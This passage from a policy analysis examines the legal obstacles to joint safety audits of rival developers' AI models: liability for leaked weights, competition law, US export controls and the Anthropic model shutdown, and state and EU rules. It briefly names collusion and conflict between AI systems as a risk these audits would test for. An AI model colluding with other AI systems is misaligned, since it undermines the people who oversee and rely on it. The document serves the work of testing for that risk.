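Liability for leaks may be the hardest rule to negotiate. A stolen unreleased model could cost its developer billions of dollars, far more than a nonprofit host could pay. A workable contract might make the host liable for negligence up to an insured limit and for deliberate theft without limit, and leave each developer to bear its own losses from an unknown flaw in the chips. Brundage and colleagues call for legal safe harbours that protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The host should also have to report a suspected leak within hours. California's SB 53 wouldn't ensure this, because it defines the theft of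 weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury.

### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals can tell one another. A joint audit could reveal release dates, future prices and the abilities of unreleased models, though developers need none of this to learn how their own models fail. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009, in a case about Dutch mobile phone companies, that competitors exchanging information at a single meeting can be unlawful.

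US agencies used to offer a safe harbour for surveys of competitors in health care, and other industries relied on it too. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five companies had to contribute, and none could account for more than 25% of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it remains a useful check. Four developers with equal weight would meet the 25% limit but not the minimum of five. The three-month rule would also be hard to follow, since findings about an unreleased model are useful because they are new.

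The auditor should give each company current results about its own model only, and delay any combined figures. It should also let each company decide alone how to respond, rather than broker a joint response. If the four companies agreed to postpone their releases until they had fixed a fault, a regulator might see that as an agreement between rivals to restrict supply.

A US law on cooperative research could reduce the risk. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit private damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Courts also weigh the venture's benefits against its harms. The law covers some kinds of testing, but not exchanges of prices or sales data that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Lawyers would have to confirm that a joint audit qualifies.

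### Export controls

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, access to weights is probably a controlled "release" of technology under US export law, but treating an answer to a prompt as a release would be a considerable stretch. An API relay is therefore in a better legal position than a facility that receives weights. Nationality matters as well as location, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

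The US has no standing export category for model weights, because in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have created one. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

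The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. A similar order during a joint audit could remove one developer's model overnight and stop tests of every combination that includes it. It might also bar the auditor's foreign staff from the room.

Before lifting the controls, the Commerce Department waived the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The developers could ask the department for a letter that names the host and auditor in the same way before the audit begins.

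US rules exempt some transfers of data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but an enclave has to decrypt the weights to run them. A developer could argue that nobody abroad has received anything readable. No court appears to have settled the question. Until the government accepts that argument, American developers should keep their weights on machines in the US. If a developer from another country faces similar limits, separate linked sites would let each company keep its weights in its own country and send only messages across the border.

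### What the laws require

None of the four main sets of rules appears to require a joint test. All of them put the duty on each developer separately.

| Rules | Main duty | Bearing on a joint audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories assess serious risks and, with exceptions, bring in outside evaluators | Lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider, but leaves the method to the developer |
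| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | They disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No requirement to test with a rival's model |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | An auditor might use joint results as evidence |

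The EU code comes closest in substance. A developer that takes the code's list seriously has to examine how its model behaves with other AI systems, and testing the model only against copies of itself gives weak evidence of that. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

Of the four sets of rules, Illinois's SB 315 comes closest in form to a rule for joint audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. However, the auditor examines one company's compliance and has no obvious right to demand a competitor's model. Nothing in the four sets of rules seems to forbid a joint test, provided the companies also comply with competition and export law.

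### Voluntary or mandatory participation

A voluntary audit could start soonest because it needs contracts instead of legislation. A developer that has chosen to take part is also more likely to lend engineers, adapt its software and explain strange results, which matters while the method is new. A law written today would have to specify enclaves, access levels and release rules that nobody has tried with several closed models.

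A voluntary scheme lets the companies with the most to hide stay out. Their absence makes the results less useful for everyone, because a test of three developers' models can't show how those models behave with a fourth developer's model. A developer may also hesitate to go first if a published failure would send its customers to a rival that avoided the test.

A legal duty would remove that advantage and could guarantee the auditor's independence and funding. But it would force companies to trust a host they hadn't chosen, and a state or national law might not reach every developer whose agents trade in its markets. A reluctant company could also technically comply while supplying a poorly adapted model and approving code as slowly as possible.

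The US approach in 2026 falls between the two. HSF Kramer question how voluntary the federal review is when the government can follow it with export controls, as it did with Anthropic after the company provided a preview. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Companies that joined a joint audit under an informal threat would not have a free choice, and they would also lack the right of appeal that formal compulsion would give them.

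A sensible first step would be a voluntary audit of released models, followed by one that includes an unreleased model. If the second audit worked, regulators could let the results count towards the audits that Illinois will require. Governments could also require audits through public procurement, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For example, a government that plans to let agents from several companies negotiate on its behalf could make joint testing a condition of the contract. A general legal duty to test models jointly would be easier to justify once joint tests had found serious failures that separate tests missed.
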